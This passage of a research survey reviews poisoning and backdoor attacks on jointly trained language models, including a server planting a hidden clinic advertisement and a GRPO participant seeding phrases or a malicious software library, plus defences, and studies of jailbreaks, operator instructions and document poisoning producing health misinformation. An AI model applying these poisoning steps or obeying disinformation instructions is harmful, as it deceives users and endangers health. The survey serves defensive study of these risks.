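Participants also have to trust the server, which can change the shared model after combining their updates. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies a server that adds a hidden advertisement to the model. The model answers medical questions normally, but when someone asks it to suggest a clinic, it recommends the one that paid for the advertisement.

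The server gets poor results if it trains the final model on invented questions and answers. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, training on questions invented by another language model made the advertisement appear in 93% of relevant answers but reduced the quality of ordinary answers from 7.69 to 4.67 out of 10. Training on public medical questions reduced quality to 5.75, and the advertisement appeared only 32% of the time.

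To avoid this damage, the server needs training text that resembles the participants' private data. It can get some from their updates, in three steps:

1. It analyses a sample of the updates to work out which words probably appeared in the private data.
2. It has another language model turn those words into plausible questions and answers, and adds the advertisement to some of them.
3. It trains the final shared model on this text just before release, when no later honest training can weaken the effect.

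In the main results for Llama 3.1, the advertisement appeared in 90–100% of relevant answers. On the medical dataset used in the earlier comparison, ordinary answers scored 7.41 or 7.04, depending on which language model wrote the text. Analysing 5–20% of the updates was enough. The method therefore undermines data privacy, the main reason for using federated learning.

The attack may not work in every system. Zhu and colleagues tested it with full-parameter training and with LoRA, but they used LoRA ranks of 512 and 1,024 because smaller ranks, which add fewer parameters, were difficult to train. Those ranks are unusually large. Ye and colleagues used 32, and Tao and colleagues used 8. Smaller LoRA updates reveal less about the private text. The test sets were also small, with 100 questions each.

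### When participants exchange text

In some joint training, participants send each other text instead of parameters. Attacks on this kind of training are the most similar to attacks delivered by a prompt, because the attacker can influence the other models only through written answers.

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The participants write several answers to each question and share them. Each participant then scores all the answers with a simple program, which usually checks the format and the final result, and trains its own model to write more like the better ones. The training signal for answer i, called its advantage, is:

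A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

Here r_i is the answer's score, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the scores for that question. Training applies the same advantage to every token in an answer. A correct answer with harmful content in its reasoning therefore earns the same reward as one without it, and the model learns the harmful content along with the rest.

For example, suppose four participants write three answers each to a maths question. The malicious participant's three answers are all correct and all contain a planted phrase. Three of the other nine answers are also correct. Correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The phrase appears in half of the answers that training encourages and in none of those it discourages, so the honest participants' models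 become more likely to write it.

Blagoev and colleagues tested four attacks on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters. One participant in four was malicious, and training lasted 100 rounds.

| What the attacker wanted honest models to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Add an irrelevant phrase to their working | Almost 100% success within 40 rounds |
| Write that 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% success |
| Use the attacker's software library in their code | Over 50% success |
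| Write needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled |

The software library is the most serious of these in practice. It could be harmless during training, and the attacker could add malicious code once people were using the model. The long answers make a model more expensive to run. The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters. Two of them, the planted phrase and the long answers, succeeded even when the attacker had no answer key and had to guess the correct result by picking the most common of several generated solutions.

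The attacker's chances depend on how the participants divide the work. When they all answer the same questions, an attacker who contributes very few answers fails because honest answers outnumber the poisoned ones. When each participant chooses its own questions and writes every answer to them, the false-arithmetic attack works almost as well with a small malicious share as with a large one. The attacker can then submit deliberate nonsense alongside correct poisoned answers, which lowers the average score and so increases the poisoned answers' advantage.

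None of this requires a jailbreak or a prompt injection. The planted text contains no instruction, and the honest models learn to imitate it because it came with a correct answer. A jailbreak could help if the participants used another language model to screen the answers, since the attacker might try to manipulate that model. Blagoev and colleagues mention this possibility but do not test it.

### Whether anyone has attacked a real training run

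None of these studies reports an attack on a real joint training run. The researchers simulated the participants on their own computers, and Ye and colleagues used a single graphics card. Blagoev and colleagues cite a real example of joint training, INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model that the company Prime Intellect trained by reinforcement learning on computers around the world. In late 2025, the group wrote that the few deployed systems of this kind were meant for testing, and that it knew of none that was active and paid its participants.

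The lack of reported attacks may mean only that strangers have had access to few joint training runs and little to gain from sabotaging one. An attack could also go unrecognised, because the harmful samples never leave the attacker's computer and honest participants with unsafe data can cause similar damage. Systems that pay people to take part would attract more strangers and give some of them a reason to cheat.

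## Whether the coordinating server can detect and repair the damage

The server cannot inspect the participants' data, but it can combine their updates using a rule that limits unusual ones, retrain the combined model on safe examples, or train a classifier to recognise malicious updates.

### Rules that limit unusual updates

*ByzSecAgg* (2023) notes that under plain averaging, a single malicious participant can cause an arbitrarily large error in the shared model. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme values. Researchers call a participant "Byzantine" if it may send any values, whether through malice or a fault.

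The two simplest rules treat each parameter separately. *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee* (2021) defines both. The median rule takes the middle of the participants' values. The trimmed mean discards a share β of the values at each end and averages the rest:

trimmed mean = (sum of the remaining values) / ((1 − 2β) × n)

Here n is the number of participants. In the earlier example, nine of ten participants lower a parameter by 0.01 and the attacker raises it by 0.20. The average change is +0.011. The median is −0.01, and so is the trimmed mean with β = 0.1, which discards the attacker's value and one honest value. The attacker has no effect on this parameter under either rule.

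Krum compares whole updates. The server first assumes a maximum number of attackers, f, and then takes three steps:

1. It measures the distance between every pair of updates.
2. It gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates.
3. It keeps the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives the condition for using Krum as n ≥ 2f + 3, where n is the number of participants and f is the number of attackers, so ten participants can include at most three attackers. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates. Engineers often prefer it because it performs better, but no one had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

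The guarantees depend on honest updates being similar. The original proof for Krum, in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), requires the random variation among honest updates to be small compared with the true update. Updates from participants who train a language model on different kinds of text may not meet that condition. *FedLNS* warns that honest variation across millions or billions of parameters can hide a malicious change.

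### Why the rules barely helped

Ye and colleagues tested six robust rules, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, against their own attack. They report in their abstract that the rules improved safety by at most 4 percentage points, but their tables show gains of up to 5.4 points on the MD-Judge classifier and 15 points on the cruder phrase search. The 5.4-point gain came from Krum, which raised the share of safe answers from 11.4% to 16.7%; it was 66.2% without an attack. Some rules did worse than plain averaging.

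Malicious updates are hard to detect mainly because, according to Ye and colleagues, harmful and ordinary training examples have nearly the same effect on a model. Honest participants train it to answer ordinary requests in detail, malicious ones train it to answer harmful requests in detail, and neither group trains it to refuse. In an older kind of attack, where a participant labels pictures of cats as dogs, the malicious update is easier to find because it directly contradicts the honest ones. When the team compared updates from ten participants, four of them malicious, the honest and malicious updates did not form separate clusters. Krum gave no weight to two of the honest participants.

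The experiment was also harder than the theory allows for, because the server picked only three of the ten participants in each round. With three attackers among the ten, the chance that at least two of them are in the same round is:

(3 × 7 + 1) / 120 = 22 / 120 ≈ 18%

In those rounds the attackers are the majority, so they control the median. Krum's condition allows no attackers when n is 3.

Small rounds are only part of the explanation. The median also failed in the medical and maths experiments by Li and colleagues, where all 15 participants took part in every round and only three were malicious. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that the shared Phi-3.5 Mini model answered harmfully. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. DnC removes updates that stand out along the main direction in which updates vary, and ClippedClustering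 limits the size of updates and groups similar ones.

| Honest participants' data | Plain averaging | Median | Geometric median | DnC | ClippedClustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 83.5% | 84.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Maths problems | 49.5% | 40.5% | 46.5% | 85.5% | 3.0% |
| Half medical, half maths | 77.5% | 80.0% | 76.0% | 82.5% | 81.0% |

ClippedClustering blocked the attack when all the honest participants had the same kind of data and failed when their data differed, probably because medical and maths updates differ from each other more than the malicious ones differ from either. This is a serious limitation, because organisations usually train together to combine different data.

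The rules sometimes help. Tao and colleagues tested seven of them with three attackers among ten participants. In one setting with Qwen2.5 7B, a filtering rule called FLAME raised the share of safe answers from 31.4% to 69.2%. In the same setting with Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the seven rules raised it only from 12.3% to 15.4%. Qwen was much safer than Llama after joint training without an attack, so a malicious update may have had to change Qwen more and so stood out more clearly. Tao and colleagues did not test that explanation.

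Newer rules compare participants in more elaborate ways. *FedGraph* (2026), a defence against backdoors, builds a graph of the relations between participants. The work this takes grows with the square of the number of participants, and the paper estimates an overhead of 30–40% for 1,000 participants training a model with a billion parameters.

### Retraining the combined model on safe examples

Ye and colleagues proposed repairing the shared model without finding the attackers. After the last round, the server fine-tunes the model for 500 steps on 1,000 examples. Some pair a harmful request with a refusal, and others pair an ordinary request with a helpful answer. The server can take the examples from an existing dataset, have another language model write them, or have the damaged model write them itself.

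The table gives the share of answers to harmful requests that MD-Judge rated as safe.

| Honest data | Attackers' data | No attack | Attack, plain averaging | Attack, best of six rules | Repair, existing dataset | Repair, another model's examples | Repair, the model's own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 66.2% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 44.2% | 84.2% | 72.9% |
| LMSYS-Chat | Written by Mistral | 66.2% | 11.4% | 16.7% | 34.3% | 83.1% | 72.7% |
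| WildChat | BeaverTails | 43.3% | 12.3% | 14.0% | 17.5% | 82.1% | 57.7% |
| WildChat | Written by Mistral | 43.3% | 5.8% | 10.2% | 13.3% | 72.5% | 62.1% |

The abstract reports a gain of up to 69 points, but the largest in the table is about 72. A model repaired with examples from another model was safer than one that nobody had attacked, probably because the honest participants' conversations contained few refusals. The aggregation rule mattered little after repair. In the LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails setting, 82% to 88% of the repaired model's answers were safe, whether the server had used plain averaging or any of the six rules.

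The repair sometimes reduced helpfulness slightly. When another model wrote the examples, the score out of 10 hardly changed with LMSYS-Chat, but with WildChat it fell from 4.54 to 4.33 in one case and from 4.40 to 4.13 in the other. The largest fall, from 4.14 to 3.73, came when the damaged model wrote its own examples. Differences of two or three tenths may be noise, since scores varied by about that much between aggregation rules even without an attack.

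A server that cannot detect whether an attack took place has to run the repair every time. In a test on WildChat with no attackers, repair with another model's examples raised the share of safe responses from 43.3% to 74.6% but lowered helpfulness from 4.75 to 4.24.

Li and colleagues found a clearer trade-off between safety and accuracy. In the experiment where the malicious participants left early, only three participants, all with safety data, trained the model in the last few rounds. The rate of harmful answers fell from as much as 65% to below 10%, but Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell by up to 3% on medical questions and by 20% on maths.

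This repair slightly reduced accuracy on medical questions, the target task, although the abstract says that it "significantly sacrifices" accuracy there. The large loss was in maths, which the participants were not training the model to do. The repair used only safety conversations, whereas Ye and colleagues' mixture also included ordinary requests. Adding some medical and maths questions might therefore have reduced the loss, but Li and colleagues did not try it.

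Neither study tested whether repair removes a backdoor. The repair examples would probably not contain the attacker's trigger, and the backdoor Hu and colleagues planted in web text survived later training on clean data. Training the model to refuse more requests would also be the wrong remedy for the attack in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), where malicious participants make the shared model refuse requests about a chosen topic.

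### A classifier that recognises malicious updates

Tao and colleagues' method, Safe-FedLLM, trains a small classifier, called a probe, before joint training begins. The researchers simulate honest and malicious participants, label their updates, and use them as training data. The probe then estimates how likely a new update is to be malicious:

s = σ(a · x + c)

Here x is the change in the LoRA parameters of the model's first layer, scaled to a length of 1. The probe learns a and c, and the function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 or more counts as malicious.

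The team tested three versions. The first scores every step of a participant's training and keeps a running record. The second scores only the finished update and averages the scores over rounds. In the third, the "shadow" version, each participant also trains a second set of LoRA parameters that the server uses only for checking. These parameters always start from the same point, so their changes remain comparable as the shared model develops.

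In the shadow version, the server reduces a participant's weight according to ρ, the share of its training steps that the probe flags:

w = (1 − ρ)^7

If the probe flags three of a participant's ten steps, the participant's weight w is 0.7^7, or about 0.08. If the round has two other participants, both unflagged, and all three have datasets of equal size, the flagged participant's share of the average falls from a third to about 4%. If the average weight in a round is below 0.2, the server discards the whole round.

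The table shows the shadow version's results for Llama 3.1 8B when the attackers used BeaverTails. Each cell gives the figure under plain averaging, then the figure with the defence.

| Malicious participants out of ten | Safe answers, LMSYS-Chat | Helpfulness, LMSYS-Chat | Safe answers, WildChat | Helpfulness, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.8% → 77.3% | 3.18 → 3.05 | 10.6% → 46.9% | 3.78 → 4.13 |
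| 3 | 14.8% → 77.1% | 3.18 → 3.20 | 7.9% → 51.4% | 3.95 → 4.10 |
| 4 | 7.3% → 75.0% | 3.28 → 2.97 | 6.5% → 51.0% | 4.01 → 4.48 |
| 5 | 7.7% → 75.4% | 3.34 → 3.06 | 5.0% → 41.5% | 3.88 → 4.42 |

Without an attack, the share of safe responses was 75.8% with LMSYS-Chat and 53.9% with WildChat, so the defence restored most or all of the lost safety. It also worked on Qwen2.5 7B, where, with three attackers, it raised the share from 44.2% to 96.9% with LMSYS-Chat and from 37.7% to 96.0% with WildChat. Helpfulness hardly changed.

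The other two versions were less reliable. In the LMSYS-Chat setting with Qwen, they reached only 58.5% and 56.7%, worse than DnC's 67.1%. On Llama, the step-by-step version also wrongly flagged up to 18% of honest updates, while the shadow version flagged under 1%.

The probe's success is compatible with Ye and colleagues' finding that malicious and honest updates look alike. Ye and colleagues measured the overall similarity of updates, and their aggregation rules had no labels showing which ones were malicious. Tao and colleagues trained their probe on labelled examples, so it could learn a difference too small to affect the overall distance between updates.

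Those labelled examples are also the method's main weakness. The probe was trained on different samples from the same sources of harmful data that the attackers later used, so its near-perfect detection rate only shows how well it detects a known attack. The method also needs a new probe for each base model, and every participant has to start from the same LoRA parameters as the simulation. The shadow version adds only about 3% to training time if the two sets of parameters train in parallel, but it raises memory use from about 21 to 41 gigabytes. It also assumes that a participant's checking parameters and submitted update come from the same data.

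In *Safe-FCL*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the same three versions when the kind of harm changed over time. Ten participants, three of them malicious, trained Llama 3.1 8B on four safety subjects in turn: physical safety, privacy, fraud and deception, and digital security. After each subject, they measured the average share of safe answers across all the subjects so far.

| Defence | After subject 1 | After subject 2 | After subject 3 | After subject 4 |
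|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 41.3% | 59.4% | 42.9% | 52.6% |
| Probe, every step | 85.3% | 93.5% | 53.1% | 93.7% |
| Probe, finished update | 57.6% | 71.7% | 47.5% | 74.9% |
| Probe, shadow version | 48.3% | 95.1% | 83.4% | 95.3% |
| Safe-FCL | 92.3% | 96.6% | 87.6% | 96.0% |

The shadow version, the strongest in the original study, added only 7 points after the first subject. An operator who released the model at that stage would have had little protection.

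Safe-FCL retrains its detector for each new subject while restricting changes that would make it forget earlier ones. Like Safe-FedLLM, it reduces the weight given to a suspicious participant's whole update, but it also limits the parts of that update that differ most from past updates. The 44-point difference between Safe-FCL and the shadow version after the first subject matters more than the final lead of 0.64 points that Ma and colleagues highlight. The detector classified updates with 96.6% accuracy on a fifth subject it had not trained on. Retraining it still requires labelled examples of malicious updates, and Ma and colleagues have not tested the defence against attackers who adapt to it or coordinate with one another.

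### Safety checks on participants' devices

*FedDetox*, from April 2026, moves the check to the participants, who can read their own data. Each participant runs a 25-million-parameter safety classifier trained to imitate the much larger Llama Guard 3. When the classifier flags a request, the training software makes a refusal the preferred answer and the original answer the rejected one.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 1.5B with ten participants, and about 40% of the prompts were harmful. The table compares the original model with the jointly trained ones.

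| Measure | Original model | Joint training, no check | Joint training with *FedDetox* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to plain requests (AdvBench) | 10.8% | 30.8% | 14.0% |
| Success of 1,405 shared jailbreaks | 83.6% | 78.5% | 74.8% |
| Success of TAP, an automated jailbreak | 67.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% |
| Accuracy on school maths (GSM8K) | 60.7% | 53.5% | 55.4% |
| Score on a test of common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 46.9% | 33.9% | 38.9% |

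Deleting the harmful answers left the AdvBench rate at 25.6%, and replacing them worked better. The model still complied with 94.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, so it had not simply learned to refuse more. But most of the shared jailbreaks still worked, as they had on the original model, and the TruthfulQA score regained less than half of what it had lost.

*FedDetox* addresses participants who do not know that their data is unsafe. It does not protect against a malicious participant, who controls the device that runs the classifier.

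Another April proposal, *SafeLM* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026), reduces each parameter's change to +1 or −1, encrypts the updates, and combines them with a median, which for two possible values is a majority vote. It also trains the model on deliberately altered inputs and checks the finished model's claims against stored evidence. The paper reports that with 20% of participants malicious, a backdoor's success rate was 6.8%, compared with 91.3% under plain averaging and 23.4% under Krum.

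It is unclear how far this result applies to language. The 98.0% accuracy that the abstract reports for detecting harmful content comes from CIC-IDS2017, a dataset of network traffic for detecting intrusions. Accuracy on clean data in the backdoor test is the same, which suggests that the test used the same dataset. The design's privacy protection also has a gap. The encryption lets a server add up the updates without reading them, but a median requires the individual values, so someone has to decrypt each update first.

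### What each defence assumes

| Defence | What it requires | What it assumes about the attacker | Can the server keep individual updates hidden from itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean, Krum | An estimate of the number of attackers, for Krum and the trimmed mean | Attackers are a minority and their updates stand out | Only with special cryptography |
| Repair after aggregation | Safe examples, or a model to write them | The damage is a general loss of refusals, not a hidden trigger | Yes |
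| Probe | Labelled updates from simulated attacks on the same base model | The real attack resembles the simulated ones | No |
| Classifier on each device | A small safety classifier that participants run | Participants are careless, not malicious | Yes |

Individual updates can reveal private data, as Zhu and colleagues showed with their dishonest server. Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server learn only the combined update, but it also hides the individual updates that Krum or a probe needs. *ByzSecAgg* tries to provide both privacy and filtering by using cryptography to run a filter similar to Krum's on hidden updates. Even if the cryptography works perfectly, the filter still depends on honest updates being alike. Repair after aggregation avoids the conflict because the server needs only the finished model.

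Most of these experiments used attackers who ignored the defence. In *Ghost in the Cloud*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, a single participant got past two common server checks, with an attack success rate of 80% and a detection rate of 7%.

The classifier that the ten shops train together never refuses anything, so the server would have to repair it with correctly labelled posts, and the server has none of its own. Taking the median of the shops' updates might remove a false pattern that appears in only one shop's data, but it might equally remove a true one, such as customers reporting a fault in a product that only that shop sells.

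## Whether the damage appears as misinformation and wrong decisions

A model that has lost its refusals or learned a false pattern does harm only when a person or a program relies on its output. Misinformation means false or misleading claims, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. To do harm, a falsehood must first be written, often by a model, then reach a conversation, document store or training set that others use, and finally change what somebody believes or does. Jailbreaks matter mainly at that first step. The experiments on document stores, training data and decisions begin with falsehoods already in place, and only one of the studies below measured people's beliefs.

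### Jailbreaks that produce health misinformation

In *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs*, Hussain, Zhao and Vincent (2025) had GPT-3.5 write jailbreaks for three false claims: that COVID-19 vaccines cause mpox, that colloidal silver (an unproven remedy) is safe for babies and pregnant women, and that the pandemic was a hoax. They collected 109 jailbreaks that had worked on GPT-3.5 and sent each three times to each of three models, for 981 answers in total. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained any explicit misinformation.

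The success rate was 89.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 85.9% for GPT-3.5 and 80.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The GPT-3.5 figure is a poor measure of that model's weakness, because the researchers had kept only attacks that already worked on it. The other two rates show that such attacks often transfer to models they were not written for. Success rates ranged from 59% to 94% depending on the type of attack. Gemini judged all the answers, including its own, and a manual review found that it had wrongly counted 18 of the 981 as misinformation. The paper gives no success rate for plain requests, so it is unclear how much the jailbreaks added.

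The researchers then compared the jailbroken answers with health posts from Reddit. Both cited fake sources, but the models wrote structured arguments, while Reddit users relied more on personal stories. Simple classifiers that used only the frequency of words and short phrases could tell the two kinds of text apart. Each test contained equal numbers of each, so guessing would score 50%.

| What the classifier had to tell apart | Best average accuracy |
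|---|---|
| False and factual Reddit posts | 86.5% |
| Jailbroken answers and false Reddit posts | 99.0% |
| Jailbroken answers and factual Reddit posts | 99.3% |

Hussain and colleagues take these results as evidence that detection is feasible. However, both kinds of text were false, so a classifier that separates them with 99% accuracy must be using something other than falsehood. Topic and style could explain the result, because the jailbroken answers covered only three claims and the researchers had asked for a single paragraph in an authoritative tone. A better test would include accurate machine-written answers on the same three subjects. Some of the supposedly human misinformation from Reddit may also be machine-written, since 305 of the 791 false posts come from sources labelled "gpt35", "gpt4" and "vicuna", which are names of language models.

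The jailbreak tax hardly matters to someone who wants misinformation, since the answer is supposed to be wrong and only has to be convincing.

An attacker who runs a chatbot can spread misinformation through it more easily than one who types into somebody else's. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) gave five models standing instructions to answer health questions incorrectly in a scientific tone, then asked each model ten questions twice. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 90B and Grok Beta each gave disinformation in all 20 answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in eight. The 88 false answers out of 100 included claims that HIV is airborne and that garlic can replace antibiotics.

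These instructions count as a jailbreak in the sense that safety training should have made the models refuse them. But they were given in the role of a developer, whose instructions the model normally follows, while a member of the public using such a chatbot would type only an ordinary question. The attack therefore shows what a dishonest operator can do with a chatbot, but doesn't show what a customer can do to an honest operator.

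There is some evidence of such chatbots outside the laboratory. The University of South Australia (2025) reports that the team found public tools already producing health disinformation in OpenAI's GPT Store, where users share customised versions of ChatGPT. RT Magazine's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Fail to Stop Health Disinformation* gives a disinformation rate of 97% for these tools. The researchers had searched for tools that seemed to give false answers, so this figure does not describe health chatbots in general. Neither account gives the number of people who used the tools.

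### Models that need no jailbreak

Many models write misinformation when someone simply asks for it. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) tested six public chat services over four days in November 2025. They sent each service 30 direct requests for health disinformation and 60 indirect ones, which disguised their purpose. They counted an answer only if it presented a false claim as fact, with no correction or disclaimer.

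| Service and model | Direct requests that produced disinformation | Indirect requests that produced disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 of 30 | 58 of 60 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 of 30 | 52 of 60 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 of 30 | 35 of 60 |

The effect of a jailbreak differed greatly between services. Gemini produced disinformation only when the request was disguised, so a test that used only direct requests would have ranked it equal to ChatGPT and Claude. With Grok, direct requests worked 63% of the time. Presenting the request as fiction raised this to 83%, but characterisation, the other disguise, lowered it to 33%.

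Safeguards can also get worse. Copilot had refused every direct request in a similar test in 2023. Copilot and ChatGPT ran closely related OpenAI models in 2025, so the difference between them may come mostly from the safeguards each company put around the model. All six services have since moved to newer models, so the individual scores are probably out of date.

However, older models remain in use. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, published in November 2026, reports that DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote nearly all the medical disinformation that researchers requested. A GPT-4o service available through Copilot wrote 35 of 50 pieces over four rounds of attempts. According to the paper, many Chinese hospitals have already built DeepSeek models into their clinical work. Hospital staff have no reason to request disinformation, so the more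 relevant danger for them is a model that repeats false claims from the records it reads.

### Effects on people's beliefs

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured how such text affects the people who read it. In four experiments with 3,996 American adults, each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with a model instructed to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again. A fact-check classed about 91% of the theories as false.

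The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed by further training, as in the attacks by Murphy and colleagues. No one needed a jailbreak prompt. The second used ordinary GPT-4o, and the third told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate claims. The fourth used newer models with their normal safeguards but gave them permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when the model argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
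|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| GPT-4o, ordinary | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Removing the safeguards made little difference. When told to promote the theory, both versions of GPT-4o tried to persuade in 97% of conversations, and their effects differed by about two points, which was not statistically significant. In this case an ordinary instruction was enough to produce harmful content, although the contamination view treats jailbreaks as the way such content gets out.

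GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, followed the instruction to promote a theory in only 21% of conversations. It usually argued against the theory, and participants' belief fell by 14 points. A model can therefore be persuasive without misleading people.

Checking individual claims would miss much of the problem, because only 26.5% of the relevant factual claims that the altered GPT-4o made in support of the theories were clearly false. Belief in the theories rose by 10.7 points even in the most accurate quarter of its conversations. The model could mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which also explains why telling it to be accurate reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

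Two other results are more reassuring. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after a second conversation corrected the false claims, and ended below its starting level. Participants were also reluctant to spread the theories. After Claude or Grok promoted a theory, the proportion of participants willing to share a post supporting it rose by less than 9 percentage points, and neither increase was statistically significant.

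In ordinary life, few readers would get an immediate, personal correction. Costello and colleagues chose undecided people, measured their beliefs right after each conversation, and had them write posts without publishing them. The results are good evidence that a model can change minds in a conversation, but they provide much less evidence about the effect of a false answer found in a dataset, or about what people later do.

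### False documents in a question-answering system

Many systems answer questions by searching a collection of documents and giving the most relevant ones to a model. An attacker who can add documents to the collection may therefore change the answers without modifying the model. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (Pan et al., 2023) reports an early test of this with models that are now several generations old.

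The researchers used 1,500 general questions, with Wikipedia as the source, and 1,534 questions about COVID-19 news. GPT-3.5 wrote one false document for each question, following ordinary instructions rather than a jailbreak prompt. The researchers tried four kinds of document: attempts at a correct answer that contained accidental errors, articles supporting a false answer, real articles altered to support a false answer, and lists that restated the false answer in different words.

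The table gives the share of questions answered correctly. Some systems searched by meaning and others by keyword. The model that read the results was either GPT-3.5 or FiD, a smaller model built to answer questions from documents.

| Search and reader | Questions | Clean documents | Accidental errors | False articles | Altered articles | Restated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, FiD | General | 49.7% | 47.4% | 42.3% | 42.8% | 30.5% |
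| Meaning, FiD | News | 23.6% | 20.1% | 15.7% | 19.3% | 11.7% |
| Meaning, GPT-3.5 | General | 37.1% | 35.1% | 30.1% | 27.3% | 23.7% |
| Meaning, GPT-3.5 | News | 20.5% | 16.8% | 13.8% | 15.4% | 9.3% |
| Keyword, FiD | General | 41.2% | 39.3% | 32.9% | 32.4% | 14.6% |
| Keyword, FiD | News | 29.0% | 18.9% | 13.5% | 23.1% | 9.1% |
| Keyword, GPT-3.5 | General | 28.2% | 28.3% | 22.6% | 19.2% | 3.5% |
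| Keyword, GPT-3.5 | News | 32.6% | 19.8% | 13.4% | 24.7% | 8.6% |

Deliberate falsehoods reduced accuracy by 14–54% in the systems that searched by meaning and by 20–87% in those that searched by keyword. These losses are relative; the 87% loss, for example, was a fall in accuracy from 28.2% to 3.5%.

The false text made up only about 0.1% of the news collection and at most 0.02% of the Wikipedia one. Its small share didn't protect the system, because a search selects documents that resemble the question, and the false ones had been written to match. Giving the reader more documents didn't help either. However, the test favored the attacker because every question had its own false document, while a real attacker would have to guess what people will ask.

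Defences had mixed results. A detector recognised false documents almost perfectly when it had trained on the same kinds of text, but did little better than guessing after training on other machine-written text. This is another reason to be cautious about the 99% accuracy of the classifiers in the Reddit comparison. A warning in the reader's instructions changed accuracy by between −7% and +8%. Splitting the documents into groups and taking the most common answer among them was more reliable. Against restated answers, it raised accuracy from 23.7% to 29.0%, well short of the 37.1% the system achieved with clean documents.

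Later research has moved to harder versions of the attack. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which false documents affect many different questions, avoid detection, or change an answer's opinions and reasoning as well as its facts. Stronger models are also vulnerable. In Wang and Mannby's tests of coding tools, the main models rejected one kind of forged record almost every time but accepted others.

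Models can also spread false statements without a jailbreak or any planned attack. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study of nine leading models and more than a million prompts. The models sometimes repeated false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes or in health discussions from social media. If a patient's notes contain a mistake, a doctor who asks a model to summarize them could receive a summary that confidently repeats it.

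### Medical falsehoods in training data

A falsehood in a document store affects an answer only if the search finds it, while one in the training data can affect any answer on the subject. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a language model's training data with medical misinformation. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful responses to adversarial test prompts rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. The false claims did not depend on a secret trigger, unlike the backdoor in the 250-document study.

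NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, describes the result as a significantly greater risk of medical harm. This refers to harmful text from the model, not injured patients. The increase was modest and matters mainly because ordinary tests missed it. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar pattern for fine-tuning, in which poisoned medical models scored close to clean ones on standard benchmarks.

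Checking the answers themselves worked better. Alber and colleagues compared statements with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. This caught 91.9% of the harmful responses, and 81.3% of the responses it flagged were harmful. The method can only check claims about relations that the database covers.

### A game that turns facts into decisions

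Most of these studies examine only whether a model gives false answers. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, October 2026) also examines decisions that depend on false facts. The false statements are in the training data from the start, and the study involves no jailbreak or backdoor trigger.

The researchers trained one copy of each model on statements that gave countries the wrong capital, such as Berlin for France. They trained a control copy on the same text, but with the correct capitals. The control matters because further training can make a model worse at a task even when every statement is true.

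The models then played a guessing game, which had not appeared in their training:

1. A board shows eight cities: the true capital, the false one from training and six others.
2. A program asks the model seven questions. Each names four of the cities and asks whether the country's capital is among them.
3. The model answers from memory. It does not see the full board or know that its answers will feed into a decision.
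4. The program picks the city that best fits the seven answers.

For each question j, the program calculates:

p_j = σ(½ × [ℓ(S_j) − ℓ(S_j^c)])

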